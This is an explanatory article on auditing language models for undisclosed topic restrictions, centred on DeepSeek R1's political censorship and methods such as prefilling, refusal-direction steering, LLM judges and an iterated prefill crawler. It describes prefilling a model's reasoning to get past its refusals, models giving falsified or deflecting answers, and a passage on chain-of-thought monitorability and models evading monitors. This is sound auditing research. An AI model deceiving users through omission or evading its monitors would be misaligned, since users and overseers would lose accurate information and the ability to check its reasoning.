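# Discovering a Language Model's Undisclosed Topic Restrictions Without a Prior List

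## Topic restrictions and what it means to find them without a list

Chat models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek will discuss almost anything, but each avoids some subjects, and their developers seldom publish a full list of them. In early 2025, a reporter tested DeepSeek R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released, and described the results in Ars Technica's *The questions the Chinese government doesn’t want DeepSeek AI to answer*. The model gave a summary when asked what happened during the Boston Massacre, but when asked the same question about the Tiananmen Square Massacre, it apologized, replied that it was "not sure how to approach this type of question yet" and offered to chat about math and coding instead.

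American models also refuse some topics. In the same test, ChatGPT and Gemini declined to explain how to hotwire a car. Political avoidance also extends beyond China. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) covers a study in which major models were likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders around the world.

A language model's restriction on discussing Tiananmen is easy to find because people already know to ask about it. Restrictions on topics that nobody thought to ask about are much harder to find. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "refusal discovery" for the task of finding the full set of topics a model refuses to discuss, without knowing any of them at the start.

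### How a model learns to avoid a subject

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Most deliberate avoidance comes later, in post-training, which turns the text predictor into a chat assistant. Post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer supplies requests with example answers and adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more probable. If the example answer to a question about explosives is a polite refusal, the model learns to refuse. In the next stage, the developer supplies two answers to the same request and marks the better one, and training makes that answer more probable relative to the other. If the better answer is a refusal and the other is an explanation, the model becomes more likely to refuse that request and similar ones.

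Even a developer who has the whole dataset does not have a complete list of what the trained model avoids, because some of the avoidance comes from generalisation that nobody planned.

Outsiders rarely get to see a model's safety training data. Tulu 3, an open model, is an exception, and Rager and colleagues counted 36 topics in 10 categories in its public safety data. They found the preference data for Claude, GPT, Gemini, Llama and Mistral largely undocumented, even though anyone can download Llama's weights. They say this is because training data is a competitive asset and exposing it can have legal consequences. National rules can add more hidden restrictions. Chinese labs must maintain a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries, according to the research institute CEIAS, and those libraries are not public.

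Restrictions can also come from sources other than post-training. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied et al., 2025) lists the selection of training data, instructions the provider places before the conversation, and separate filters on inputs and outputs, but a user sees only the combined result.

### Refusal, deflection and omission

A topic restriction is a model or service's tendency to avoid a subject it could otherwise discuss. The definition does not require intent because, as Noels and colleagues concede, an outside observer often cannot tell whether the avoidance is deliberate. It excludes ignorance, so a model that has no information about a village election does not count as restricted on that topic.

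Avoidance takes three forms:

- A refusal is an answer that says the model cannot or will not do what the user asked. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, asked R1 to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square and got "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question."
- A deflection changes the subject or gives a stock line without openly refusing. Asked about the background to Taiwan's independence movement, R1 recited that Taiwan has always belonged to China.
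- An omission looks like a complete answer but leaves out or falsifies the restricted facts. *Refusal Steering* (2025) prints an account of Tiananmen Square in 1989 that describes New Year lanterns, parades and 50 types of dumplings, and never mentions the protests or the crackdown.

Open refusals can be a small share of a model's avoidance. Naseh and colleagues collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 avoided and that three comparison models did not flag as harmful. R1 gave a stock pro-government answer to 97.3% of them and explicitly refused only 2.7%. An auditor who searched only for apologies would have missed nearly all of these cases. The count also covers only those two kinds of response, so an answer like the one about the dumplings would have passed as normal. All three forms of avoidance are therefore worth measuring, even though the name "refusal discovery" suggests something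 narrower.

### What the auditor may do

The methods an auditor can use depend on the access the developer allows. With black-box access, the auditor sends text and reads the model's replies. Anyone with an account has this access, and many commercial services offer no other kind.

The next step up is prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer or reasoning and the model continues from there. This works because a model produces text one token at a time, each conditioned on everything before it. A refusal usually starts in the opening words, so if those words already say something else, the likeliest continuation is often to stay on the subject. Rager and Bau (2025), in *Auditing AI Bias*, tried this on R1 within days of its release. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and they started that reasoning with "I know this." The model went on to describe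 the student protesters, the declaration of martial law, the use of military force and a death toll estimated in the thousands. Given the plain question, the same model had written that it did not know how to approach it, so the prefilled response is strong evidence that R1 was not simply ignorant.

The words inserted in a prefill can bias the answer toward what the auditor expects, so Rager and colleagues test each suspected topic again without the prefill before they count it. Prefilling is also not available for every model. In 2025 they reported that Anthropic offered it for Claude, while OpenAI, Gemini and Grok did not.

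White-box access lets an auditor read and change a model's weights and internal activations, the numbers the model computes between input and output. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) identified a refusal direction: moving the activations along it makes refusal more or less likely. Pushing them toward refusal made a model decline to list present continuous verbs, saying that this would be "illegal and unethical". *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared the internals of different models and found a feature for alignment with the Chinese government in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. When the feature was turned up, the model described the government's actions in 1989 as aimed at "maintaining social stability and national unity".

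Someone who holds the weights can also prefill the model's responses and ask it ordinary questions, so white-box access includes the two lower levels. But any filter the company runs around the model stays on the company's servers, so an auditor who wants to know what users experience still has to query the hosted service.

### The task, stated exactly

Let T be the collection of all topics one could ask about, and for each topic t fix some way of drawing questions about it. The avoidance rate a(t) is the probability that the model refuses, deflects or omits when it receives a question drawn in that way. Choose a threshold τ, for instance one half. The restricted set is then

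R = { t in T : a(t) > τ }

The auditor receives the model, a budget of B queries and no candidate list, and must return a set F that matches R as closely as possible. Two scores measure the match:

recall = |F ∩ R| / |R|

precision = |F ∩ R| / |F|

Recall is the share of real restrictions that the auditor found, and precision is the share of reported restrictions that are real. If a model has 40 restricted topics and the auditor reports 30, of which 24 are real, recall is 0.6 and precision is 0.8.

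An auditor cannot write down all of T and can only estimate a(t) from a handful of questions. Rager and colleagues put six requests on each candidate topic to the model and count the topic as refused if at least half fail. If the six outcomes are independent, a topic that the model avoids 30% of the time has about a 26% chance of being counted as refused, and one that it avoids 70% of the time has about a 7% chance of being missed. At six queries per topic, a budget of 1,000 queries covers at most 166 topics. Since T is effectively endless, most of the difficulty lies in choosing which topics to test.

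A tester can calculate recall only by knowing R, which requires a ground-truth model, one whose restrictions are already known. Rager and colleagues used Tulu 3 for this. Their Iterated Prefill Crawler, a program that prefills the model's response to make it list forbidden topics and then follows up on each one, recovered 30 of the 36 topics, a recall of 0.83. But those 36 are the topics in the training data, and the model may have learned to avoid others. If a method reports a topic outside the 36, it could be a mistake or a real restriction that arose by generalisation. The training data can't be used to tell which, so testers have to question the model further to measure precision.

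### How large is a topic?

The definition of R assumes a given collection of topics, and the restrictions it identifies depend on how finely those topics are divided. For example, a model might be asked 200 questions about Chinese politics, including three about each of ten named dissidents, and avoid only those 30. If "Chinese politics" is one topic, its avoidance rate is 15%, which is below a threshold of one half, so the list of restrictions is empty. If each dissident is a separate topic, the same answers produce a list of ten restrictions, each with an avoidance rate of 100%.

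In real models, a restriction can cover a single person or only some questions about that person. Hyperallergic's *"Who Is Ai Weiwei?" DeepSeek Refuses to Say* reports that DeepSeek's chatbot refused to answer that question about the artist. Fortune (2025) ran a small version of R1 on a laptop, and it gave information about the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, but would not say whether he had done any bad things. "Xi Jinping" is therefore too broad a label for this restriction, and "criticism of politicians" is wrong because the model answered the same question about Donald Trump.

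Whether a model refuses a request can depend as much on the task as on the subject. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) uses sets of requests that differ in one respect at a time. One request asks for help organising a peaceful sit-in in Chongqing and Changsha against the Chinese government's campus-speech guidelines. A second moves the sit-in to Boston and Denver, and a third moves it to the invented towns of Mapleton and Springdale. Other requests keep the cities and the grievance but ask for a personal essay. If a model helps with the essay but declines to help with the sit-in, it is not avoiding the whole topic of campus speech in China.

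A model's own account of its restrictions can also vary in detail. Rager and Bau prefilled R1's reasoning so that it would list the points it should not mention. The list contained particular subjects in English, such as Falun Gong and Tibetan independence, and broad classes in Chinese, such as any misconduct involving the Chinese Communist Party. Both lists may well describe the same disposition, but Rager and Bau warn that they do not yet understand how such lists relate to the model's behaviour.

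Rager and colleagues call the raw phrases that a search produces "terms" and the groups they sort them into "topics". They tried to merge duplicates using a numerical measure of similarity, but no single cut-off worked, because a phrase could score as closer to an unrelated phrase at the same level of abstraction than to a more specific phrase about the same thing. They had a language model do the grouping instead. It seems safest to search with narrow topics and merge them afterwards, because an auditor who has recorded only "Chinese politics: 15%" cannot recover the ten names. Recall figures from two audits are comparable only if both divide the topics the same way.

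### Fixed lists and open search

The obvious alternative is to write a benchmark of a few hundred sensitive questions, ask them all and count the refusals. This can confirm a suspected restriction, but it cannot find one that the benchmark's writers did not expect. Noels and colleagues asked 14 models about 2,371 political figures, using the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the name. Because every item on the list is a person, this method could find a restriction on an event, a slogan or a company only by accident. The selection also required a Wikipedia article in all six official languages of the United Nations, which excludes dissidents known mainly at home, whom a censor might care about a great deal.

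Some restrictions are hard to guess. According to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen has "no tolerance for Winnie the Pooh", which makes sense only to someone who knows that Chinese internet users mock Xi with the character. Tulu 3's safety data covers users who share a dream or express curiosity, which someone listing sensitive subjects would be unlikely to include. Its developers covered these cases because they wanted the model to avoid posing as a human.

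A fixed list can also measure something other than what its title suggests. Naseh and colleagues examined a public set of 1,156 prompts on topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party and found that o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model, refused around 83% of them. Many of the prompts were harmful requests with a Chinese setting, so a high refusal rate would be weak evidence of political restrictions.

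Rager and colleagues offer a further case against fixed tests, but it is only a modest reason to prefer open search. The search company Perplexity released R1-1776, a version of R1 retrained to remove the censorship, which had passed a fixed benchmark for censorship. Rager and colleagues' crawler still found many refusals on subjects sensitive to the Party, but it was testing a copy whose weights had been compressed to 8 bits to save computing power. Perplexity had evaluated the uncompressed model, which refused none of the ten topic clusters in question. Running the old benchmark on the compressed copy might have caught the problem just as well. The case is a good reason to audit the version that users actually get, because Perplexity's own service was then running the model in compressed form.

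Fixed lists also have advantages. They take few resources to run, anyone can rerun them later, and every model gets the same questions. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on one set of political claims and compared how often each complied with harmless requests and with requests critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the harmless requests but only 18% of those critical of China. Compliance dropped by less than 10 points for ten of the 19 models, and it rose from 70% to 83% for Claude Opus 5. An open search could not have produced that comparison, because each model would have received different questions.

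A fixed list also makes it easy to add controls. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) asked R1 to comment on 646 politically sensitive issues, each introduced as a social issue "in China", and used a separate baseline set of prompts with the same wording but no mention of the country. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) paired 100 questions on politically sensitive topics in China with 100 on sensitive topics in American politics, and R1 diverged from the comparison models only on the Chinese set. Without the American set, general caution about politics would have explained the result equally well.

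A search can supply the topics for a list, and researchers can then use the list to track those topics across models and over time. They still need to repeat the search because models change and because a developer can train a model to pass any public set of questions.

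## Deciding whether a model has avoided a topic

A topic's avoidance rate is the share of replies that avoid it, so an auditor has to label each reply as avoided or answered. A search can produce thousands of replies, too many for a person to read, so auditors automate the labelling by matching phrases, measuring how closely a reply resembles a stock refusal, or asking a second language model to judge. Any mistakes in the labels carry over into the final list of avoided topics.

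### Phrase lists and stock refusals

The simplest test is to search a reply for phrases that refusals tend to contain. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* uses twelve, including "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI", and counts a reply as a refusal if it contains any of them. This test takes almost no compute and always gives the same result for the same reply, but it produces both false positives and false negatives. It would flag a news summary that quotes a minister saying "I cannot support this bill", and it would miss a reply such as "Let's talk about something else".

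Phrase lists often miss refusals more than they wrongly flag answers. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared a list of 31 phrases with two people's labels for 200 replies from 32 models. Of the replies the list flagged, 93% were refusals, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models declined indirectly. In *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), a phrase list never flagged an answered request but found only 36% of refusals.

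Broader lists can cause the opposite error. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) also searched for policy references, ethics disclaimers and misuse warnings, and its patterns flagged half of 200 replies, more than the human annotators did. The patterns in *Steering the CensorShip* (Cyberey and Evans, 2025) include statements that something is illegal or "not accurate", and an honest account of Chinese protest law could easily contain both.

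Phrase lists also go out of date. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classified the refusals of 16 models and found that OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals. By early 2026 the rate was between 0% and 4%, so a search for "I'm sorry" would miss nearly all of the newer refusals.

Embedding similarity depends less on exact wording. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) uses this to discover which facts a developer has trained a model to withhold. It scores each reply by its highest similarity to any of 21 stock refusals, scores it again using phrase patterns, and counts it as a refusal if either score is at least 0.5. The search built on this test identified the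 withheld subject in all of its single-target experiments. But it asked many questions about each candidate, so it could succeed even if many individual labels were wrong.

This test is known to raise a false alarm when a biography says "There is no information about her" in describing someone's early life, because the wording closely resembles a model admitting that it doesn't know. The researchers needed a separate rule to exclude such sentences. Missed deflections are harder to fix. When R1 recites that Taiwan has always belonged to China, the reply doesn't resemble any stock refusal, so embeddings would probably detect it little better than phrases would.

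### Language models as judges

A judge is a language model that reads a reply, usually along with the question, and returns a label. Researchers test judges against human labels, but the raw share of agreement can mislead. If only 10% of replies are refusals, a judge that always returns "answered" agrees with people 90% of the time. Many studies therefore also report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

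Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The two people who labelled the replies for *A Blind Spot in Alignment* agreed on 90.5% of them, which gives a kappa of 0.81. An automatic method that reaches about 0.8 therefore agrees with people roughly as well as people agree with each other.

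Two other studies help interpret the figures. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) tested WildGuard, a classifier that can detect refusals, on replies to XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that look similar. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) used the majority vote of three judges.

| Method | Study | Agreement with people | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | *Beyond a Single Direction* | 68% | – |
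| Phrase list | *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | 77.5% | 0.54 |
| Phrase patterns | *Defensive Refusal Bias* | 80% | 0.60 |
| Phrase list | *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | 90% | 0.80 |
| Judge trained to detect refusals | *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | 90% | 0.80 |
| Panel of three judges | *Refusal-Gated Decoding* | 90% | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | 94% | 0.88 |
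| GPT-5.5 | Li and colleagues | 95% | 0.86 |
| WildGuard | *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | 96.3% | 0.93 |

Judges do better than phrase lists wherever a study tested both on the same replies. The highest figure, WildGuard's, leaves out replies on which the annotators disagreed. Including them lowers its agreement to 89.5%. The panel made five errors in 50 replies. In all five, it called the reply a refusal and the three human annotators had split two to one. Much of the remaining error therefore comes from disagreement about what a refusal is, which written rules can reduce. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) told its judge to count a reply with no substance, such as one that only says "I must clarify", as a refusal, and a reply that only asks for missing information as ambiguous. Li and colleagues told theirs to go by what the reply does, because models sometimes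 announce a refusal and then answer anyway.

A content-safety classifier is unsuited to detecting refusals on harmless topics, because it judges whether a text is dangerous. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that it will correctly label a refusal to discuss something harmless as "safe", and so miss the refusal. When a request is harmful, a refusal is usually safe and a compliant answer is usually dangerous, which is probably why a safety model could reach 86% agreement in *Beyond a Single Direction*.

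Judges can also fail to return a label. GPT-5.5 refused to classify about 16 (0.5%) of the 3,200 replies that Li and colleagues collected. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned an empty label for 4% of 4,065 replies, and the researchers counted these as "other". Most of the replies they read in that category were safety refusals. If a judge refuses to label replies on the same topics that the model under test avoids, the missing labels will fall on the restricted topics. It is safer to record these cases as missing and send them to a judge from another developer. This should reduce consistency only slightly, since Claude Opus 4.8, which Li and colleagues ran as a second judge, had a kappa of 0.87 with GPT-5.5.

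### Why the wording of the question matters

Even a perfect judge can't detect a restriction that the question doesn't trigger. Rager and colleagues first put each candidate term into a fixed template such as "What do you think of [topic]?" This worked for explicitly sensitive subjects such as fraud and misinformation but missed restrictions that depend on the kind of request. Tulu 3's safety data, for example, covers incomplete requests. "What do you think of incomplete requests?" is a complete request, so a model can answer it with advice on asking better questions. The restriction appears only when the user's request is actually incomplete.

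Rager and colleagues have the model under test write six realistic one-sentence requests for help for each term their crawl finds. The instructions give "Instructions for baking a cake" as an example term and "Can you help me bake a cake?" as the matching request, and they switch to Chinese if the term contains Chinese characters. The model then receives its own requests as if a user had sent them. A refusal to write a request counts the same as a refusal to carry it out. The researchers describe this step as essential for high recall.

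The method has drawbacks. A refusal to help with human trafficking is weak evidence that the model would decline to explain how trafficking works, so an auditor should ask a neutral question as well. The model could also write unusually mild requests about the subjects it avoids, which would hide some restrictions. Rager and colleagues do not state how they decide that a single reply is a refusal, so readers cannot tell from the paper how many of their labels are wrong.

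### Three refusals out of six

Suppose that a model refuses each request about a topic with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it refuses at least three of six, enough for the topic to count as refused, is

P(flagged) = Σ C(6, k) p^k (1 − p)^(6−k), summed over k = 3, 4, 5, 6

where C(6, k) is the number of ways to choose k requests out of six. If p is one half, all 64 patterns of refusals and answers are equally likely, and 42 of them contain three or more refusals, so the rule flags the topic in 66% of tests. The figure is above half because a three-three tie counts as refused. At p = 0.05 the rule flags the topic in only 0.22% of tests, so among 1,000 innocent topics that the model refuses 5% of the time, about 2 end up on the list. The rule is good at rejecting innocent topics, but for topics near the threshold the result is largely luck.

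All of this assumes correct labels. If the labelling method recognises a share r of refusals and wrongly flags a share f of answers, the refusal rate that the auditor sees is

p′ = r p + f (1 − p)

The counts in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* give r = 0.56 and f = 0.04 for the phrase list, and r = 0.93 and f = 0.12 for the judge trained to detect refusals. With those values, the chance of flagging a topic becomes:

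| True refusal rate | Perfect labels | Phrase list | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 6% |
| 30% | 26% | 9% | 38% |
| 50% | 66% | 26% | 70% |
| 70% | 93% | 47% | 92% |

An auditor using the phrase list is more likely to miss a topic that the model refuses 70% of the time than to find it. The judge is more likely to find such a topic than miss it, but would wrongly list about 59 of 1,000 innocent topics as restricted, compared with 2 for the phrase list. The figure of 59 is probably too high, because the study measured f on replies about biosecurity, where partial answers are common and hard to label. Even so, a judge with 90% agreement can produce a list with many false entries when most candidate topics are innocent.

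Assuming independence also understates how many innocent topics the rule flags, because one model writes all six requests from the same instructions and they tend to resemble each other. In the extreme case where all six always get the same result, the rule flags 50 of the 1,000 innocent topics even with perfect labels. An auditor can guard against this by testing each flagged topic again with six new requests in different wording, which adds few requests because few topics are flagged. A second round won't help if the judge makes the same mistake about a topic every time.

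### Reasoning that stops at once

Reasoning models offer another signal because they write out their thinking before they answer. Rager and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1-70B, a Llama model that DeepSeek retrained on R1's outputs, and noticed that it often closed its reasoning section immediately after opening it, then gave a stock refusal. They call this thought suppression, and a program can detect it without interpreting the answer.

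On a balanced set of 300 refusals and non-refusals, thought suppression had a recall of 0.96 and a precision of 0.60 as a sign of refusal. If half of the replies were refusals, it appeared in 144 of 150 refusals and about 96 of 150 non-refusals. Some of those 96 were harmless answers of three sentences or fewer, and others were longer replies that followed the Chinese Communist Party's official positions. The longer replies can be deflections, so thought suppression may be a better sign of avoidance in general than its precision for refusals suggests. Similarly, Cyberey and Evans found that in Qwen models retrained on R1's outputs, more than 44% of the outputs on sensitive prompts showed thought suppression without containing any refusal phrase.

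The signal also misses some cases. Naseh and colleagues gave their 10,030 prompts to six of these smaller R1 models and found a few replies in which the model wrote some reasoning, sometimes incoherent, and then refused.

Does empty reasoning cause refusals, or does it only accompany them? Rager and colleagues forced DeepSeek-R1-70B to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless queries that it normally answers. It refused three, including a question about types of tea. They then looked at logits, the scores that a model gives to each possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. They took the logit of "Sorry", a common first word in the model's refusals, and subtracted the logit of "Okay". They measured this difference at the start of the answer, once with empty reasoning and once with normal reasoning, and divided:

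S = (Sorry − Okay, empty reasoning) / (Sorry − Okay, normal reasoning)

The result was 3.43 ± 1.21, which they interpret as evidence that thought suppression makes refusal more likely. That follows only if the difference in the denominator is positive. If it is +1, "Sorry" starts out 2.7 times as probable as "Okay", and multiplying the difference by 3.43 makes it about 31 times as probable. If it is −1, "Okay" starts out more probable, and the same ratio means that empty reasoning makes "Sorry" even less likely relative to "Okay". The paper does not give the sign, and a negative difference is quite possible on harmless questions. The three refusals in 100 are easier to interpret. They show that skipping the reasoning seldom causes a refusal when the subject is harmless.

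### Deflection and omission

Most published agreement figures come from harmful requests, which models tend to refuse openly. Li and colleagues found that 90% of refusals in their data were explicit. Political avoidance can be much less explicit. R1 openly refused fewer than 3% of the political prompts that Naseh and colleagues collected. A judge that does well on bomb-making requests could therefore do much worse on questions about Tiananmen.

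Agreement also drops as the labels become subtler. GPT-5.5's kappa with human labels was 0.88 for whether a refusal was explicit, but 0.61 for whether the reply gave substantial help with something other than what the user wanted, which is close to a definition of deflection.

One remedy is to tell the judge what to look for. *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) had its judge count deflections, omissions and state-aligned answers as refusals, after finding that phrase patterns did not work on the models it studied. *Telling FIBS* (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to label each answer to sensitive questions about China as truthful, deceptive or a refusal, and to score its deceptiveness from 0 to 100. The study then discarded refusals because its subject was deception, but an auditor would keep them.

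A judge like this can catch a falsehood only if it has the correct information. Any recent model has enough information about Tiananmen Square to reject an account of lanterns and dumplings. For a local protest that few sources cover, it might accept an invented story, and a judge with the same restriction as the model under test might accept one about Tiananmen too. A reference text helps with both problems. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) breaks text into single claims that make sense on their own, with dates and places included. An auditor can split a reference text the same way and check which claims the reply omits or contradicts. But someone searching without a prior list won't have a reference for every new topic, so this method works better for confirming a suspected restriction than for discovering a new one.

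### Comparing the reasoning with the answer

Evaluators can sometimes check a reasoning model's answer against its reasoning, because facts that appear in the reasoning but not in the answer were available to the model. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara tested this on DeepSeek-R1 in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, using the company's API in February and March 2025. They wrote prompts in Chinese on 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives articles censored in China, and on 20 baseline topics unrelated to China, such as the Maui wildfires.

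Only 12 topics (1.9%) produced no reply at all: the API returned an error for four and an empty reply for eight. For the rest, they counted how many of the topic's keywords appeared in the reasoning and in the answer:

relevance = 100 × (topic words in the answer) / (topic words in the reasoning)

Of the 646 topics, 72 (11.1%) scored zero, meaning that the reasoning was on topic but the answer contained none of the keywords. No baseline topic scored zero, but there were only 20 of them, and even at the same 11.1% rate there would be about a 10% chance of seeing no zeros. The scores as a whole are better evidence, as they were significantly lower for sensitive topics than for baseline ones, both for specific events (p = 0.001) and for general issues (p = 0.029).

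Keyword scoring can give zero to an answer that discusses the subject in other words, and 100 to one that repeats the topic's name and then recites the official position. Qiu and colleagues therefore also gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, and treated the result as the answer that R1 should have given. Words such as "objective", "data" and "government" often appeared in this expected answer but not in the real one, and "transparency" was missing for 52 of the event topics. "Innovation" was more common in R1's real answers. Some of these differences may have nothing to do with suppression, because V3 is a different model. V3 may also avoid the same subjects as R1, in which case the expected answer would itself be incomplete.

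The comparison fails when the restriction affects the reasoning too. About a quarter of the historical topics triggered censorship, yet the expected and actual answers in that group were very similar, possibly because the reasoning had already drifted from the question. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a clearer case, in which R1, asked about Taiwan, wrote in its reasoning that it must "accurately convey the core position of the One China principle", and then did so. An auditor looking for a gap between reasoning and answer would find none. The comparison also fails under thought suppression, which leaves no reasoning to compare with the answer.

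Auditors may learn less from the written reasoning of some newer models. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is substantially less useful for monitoring than that of earlier models, and work by Nanda showing that the model can solve complex problems without writing any reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), however, cites evaluations by Guan and colleagues in which most current frontier models were "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable". It also cites evidence that models struggle to evade monitoring on tasks that they can only solve by writing out their reasoning. But a model can decline to discuss Tiananmen without any intermediate steps, so that evidence gives auditors little reason to expect written reasoning to reveal avoidance.

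Comparing the reasoning with the answer is still worth doing on 2026 models that show their full reasoning, because a fact that appears in the reasoning but not in the answer remains good evidence of suppression. A match between the two is now very weak evidence that the model has held nothing back.

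## Making the model name its own restricted topics

The simplest way to find a model's restrictions is to ask the model what they are. Rager and colleagues wrote more than twenty such questions, including "What won't you help with?" and "Can you describe your content policy?", and asked them repeatedly. The answers are useful only if the model describes its own behaviour accurately, and a model trained to avoid a subject may also avoid naming it.

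### Can models predict their own refusals?

Gondil (2026) tested this in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* with 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, such as weapons, fraud and self-harm, at five levels from clearly safe to clearly harmful. Each request also had two paraphrases, making 900 requests per model. The model first predicted whether it would refuse, then received the same request in a fresh conversation. The table gives the share of correct predictions, overall and by how often the model actually refused the request.

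| Requests | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 95.7% | 93.0% | 88.9% | 80.0% |
| Refused 0–20% of the time | 98.8% | 93.8% | 96.4% | 68.7% |
| Refused 20–40% | 77.8% | 75.0% | 66.0% | 55.6% |
| Refused 60–80% | 78.8% | 75.0% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| Refused 80–100% | 96.5% | 100% | 95.8% | 98.9% |

The Claude and GPT models predicted well whether they would refuse a request when their behaviour was consistent, but much less well when it varied with the wording. Llama predicted that it would refuse almost a third of the requests that it consistently answered.

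The overall accuracy figures are inflated because models answer most of the requests. Gondil reports that models refused 0.3% of borderline requests and 57% of likely harmful ones. If they also refused every clearly harmful request and none of the milder ones, always predicting "I will answer" would be right about 74% of the time. Llama's 80% accuracy may therefore be little better than making that same prediction every time.

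Gondil tested each request in three wordings, so the only possible refusal rates were 0, one third, two thirds and 1, unless a reply was missing. Finding almost no requests with a rate between 40% and 60% therefore doesn't support Gondil's conclusion that few requests are borderline for models.

The main limitation for refusal discovery is that the models only had to recognise requests they would refuse. An auditor with no list needs the model to come up with the topic itself, which is harder. AI companies' public usage policies also discuss all ten topics at length. A model could predict its refusals on fraud very well and still be unable to name a political restriction that its developer never published.

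### How the Iterated Prefill Crawler works

Instead of relying on a question, Rager and colleagues' Iterated Prefill Crawler uses prefilling to make the model continue a list. It begins with one seed, the generic phrase "a sensitive topic", and repeats five steps:

1. It draws a seed at random and asks the model to explain it. It prefills the answer, or the reasoning if the model has any, with an opening that announces a list of things the model avoids and stops at the first item.
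2. It keeps the first ten items that the model writes, because longer lists tended to repeat themselves.
3. It translates Chinese items into English, tidies the text, and discards any item whose embedding is too similar to that of an earlier term. The researchers chose the cut-off using 154 pairs of terms that they had labelled by hand as duplicate or distinct.
4. It tests each remaining term with six requests and no prefill, and counts the term as refused if at least three fail.
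5. It adds the refused terms to the seeds.

After the crawl, a language model groups the refused terms into topics. Its instructions are to make the groups as specific as single dates, events or laws, and to put terms that make no sense in a separate group.

The model under test then ranks the topics by sensitivity. It sees two at a time and picks the more restricted one, and the researchers convert its choices into Elo ratings, which chess federations use to rank players. If topics A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the standard formula gives A an expected score of

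E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If the model picks A, A's rating rises by 32 × (1 − E_A) and B's falls by the same amount. Beating an equally rated topic adds 16 points, and beating one rated 400 points higher adds about 29.

The ranking depends partly on which pairs of topics the model is given. Across repeated rankings with different random pairs, Elo gave an average Kendall's τ of 0.82 when every topic had the same number of comparisons, while counting wins gave 0.69. A τ of 0.82 means that two rankings put about 91% of pairs in the same order. The ranking is therefore fairly stable, but it reflects what the model labels as sensitive, and the researchers do not report whether the model also refuses the highest-ranked topics most often.

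### Two rounds on an invented model

Suppose a chat model refuses the usual dangerous requests and also avoids discussing a ferry disaster that embarrassed the government in its developer's home country. An auditor who has never heard of the disaster starts the crawler with "a sensitive topic".

In round 1, the model lists ten terms. The crawler discards "firearms" as a duplicate of "weapons" and "breaking into computers" as a duplicate of "hacking", then tests the other eight. Six become seeds. In round 2, the crawler randomly picks "criticism of the transport ministry". Six of the ten new terms duplicate earlier ones, leaving four to test.

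| Round | Term | Requests refused | New seed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | weapons | 6 of 6 | yes |
| 1 | hate speech | 6 of 6 | yes |
| 1 | hacking | 5 of 6 | yes |
| 1 | illegal drugs | 5 of 6 | yes |
| 1 | self-harm | 4 of 6 | yes |
| 1 | criticism of the transport ministry | 3 of 6 | yes |
| 1 | gossip | 1 of 6 | no |
| 1 | religion | 0 of 6 | no |
| 2 | the 1994 ferry sinking | 6 of 6 | yes |
| 2 | the transport minister's resignation | 4 of 6 | yes |
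| 2 | ferry safety inspections | 2 of 6 | no |
| 2 | rail fares | 0 of 6 | no |

The crawler took two rounds to find the ferry sinking, though neither the auditor nor the seed mentioned ferries. Testing accounts for nearly all of the calls. The 12 terms need 144 calls if the model writes each test request in a separate call, while the two lists need only two.

### The benchmark on Tulu-3-8B

Rager and colleagues compared the crawler with simply asking the model by running both on Tulu-3-8B, the 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3. They checked the results against the 36 topics in the model's publicly available safety data.

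| Category | Topics | Plain asking | Crawler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful language, malicious uses, misinformation, privacy, safety concerns, social impact, incomplete requests | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Requests that treat the model as a human | 11 | 7 | 7 |
| Requests with no definite answer | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Requests the model cannot technically fulfil | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 36 | 28 | 30 |

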